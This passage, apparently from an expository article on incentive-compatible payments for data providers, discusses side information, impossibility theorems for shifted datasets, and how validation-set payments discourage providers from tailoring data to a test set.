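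Side information also reduces the value of inspecting. After a favourable assessment, an inspection improves the provider's expected Brier score by only 0.006. With an inspection cost of 0.01 and a scale of 1, she would skip the inspection even if the buyer checked every item. This may not matter to a buyer who wants one good forecast, since the inspection would add little, but a buyer who wants independent observations has to pay more or check more items.

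Zheng and colleagues prove another impossibility theorem for datasets. They consider a provider whose records differ from the validation data by a constant shift, perhaps because its instrument reads low. The provider knows the shift and the buyer doesn't. Using the same normal prior and noise as in the table, suppose one provider measures 4 and knows that there is no shift. Another measures 2 and knows that the validation data run 1 higher than its own. Both expect a validation record of 2, with the same uncertainty, so no payment can make the first strictly prefer to report 4 and the second strictly prefer to report 2. By their theorem, any payment that is truthful for every shift must give the same expected reward to all datasets of the same size, whatever their average.

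Suppose a provider knows $\theta$ itself. Its records then tell it nothing more about the validation set, so the expected reward for submitting a given file doesn't depend on what the provider observed. Honesty can therefore be best for every dataset only if all files have the same expected reward.

Sometimes a provider can disclose what it knows. Sim and colleagues let providers have different relationships to $\theta$, so a company whose house prices run higher by a constant can tell the organiser instead of altering its data. They also define a provider's "true" dataset as the one that fully captures its knowledge, which may mean removing outliers or adding altered copies of images, so even synthetic records can count as truthful. They suggest that an organiser who wants records exactly as collected should make these helpful changes herself, so that providers gain nothing by making them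 first.

### Tailoring data to the test

A provider who learns the validation set can earn more by inventing data than by reporting honestly. If the provider with three heads and one tail learns that the validation set is two tails, an honest report earns her −0.847, while submitting 40 invented tails earns her 1.05.

Under simpler payments, knowing only the general make-up of the test set can be enough. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, two classes of records have values normally distributed around 1 and −1, with variance 1. Everyone knows that the buyer's test set is half positive and half negative. The buyer trains a classifier whose boundary is halfway between the lowest positive record and the highest negative one, and pays based on how well it performs on the test set.

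Suppose a provider has 900 positive records and 100 negative ones. With so many positives, the lowest is likely to be unusually low, and the boundary typically falls near −0.35 instead of the ideal 0. The provider can move the boundary close to 0 by deleting about five of the lowest positives, which raises test accuracy from about 83 to 84 per cent. The buyer then loses rare records she might need for another purpose.

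The validation-set payment removes this incentive if the model correctly describes how both datasets are generated. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, providers changed their data to resemble the test set. Copying selected records raised test accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85 but lowered the average validation-set payment from 2.45 to 2.42. Deleting records left accuracy at 0.86 and lowered the payment from 2.14 to 1.78. Adding random records lowered both accuracy and the payment.

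A buyer may want to publish part of the validation set so that providers can see whether their data are suitable. Zheng and colleagues show how to do this safely. If $S$ is the published part and $R$ the hidden part, she pays

$$\log p(R \mid D, S) - \log p(R \mid S).$$

Providers get no credit for predicting $S$, and reporting honestly is again their best way to predict $R$. The correction works only for disclosures the buyer knows about. Each record she publishes leaves less to pay for, and if she publishes the whole set, every file earns zero.
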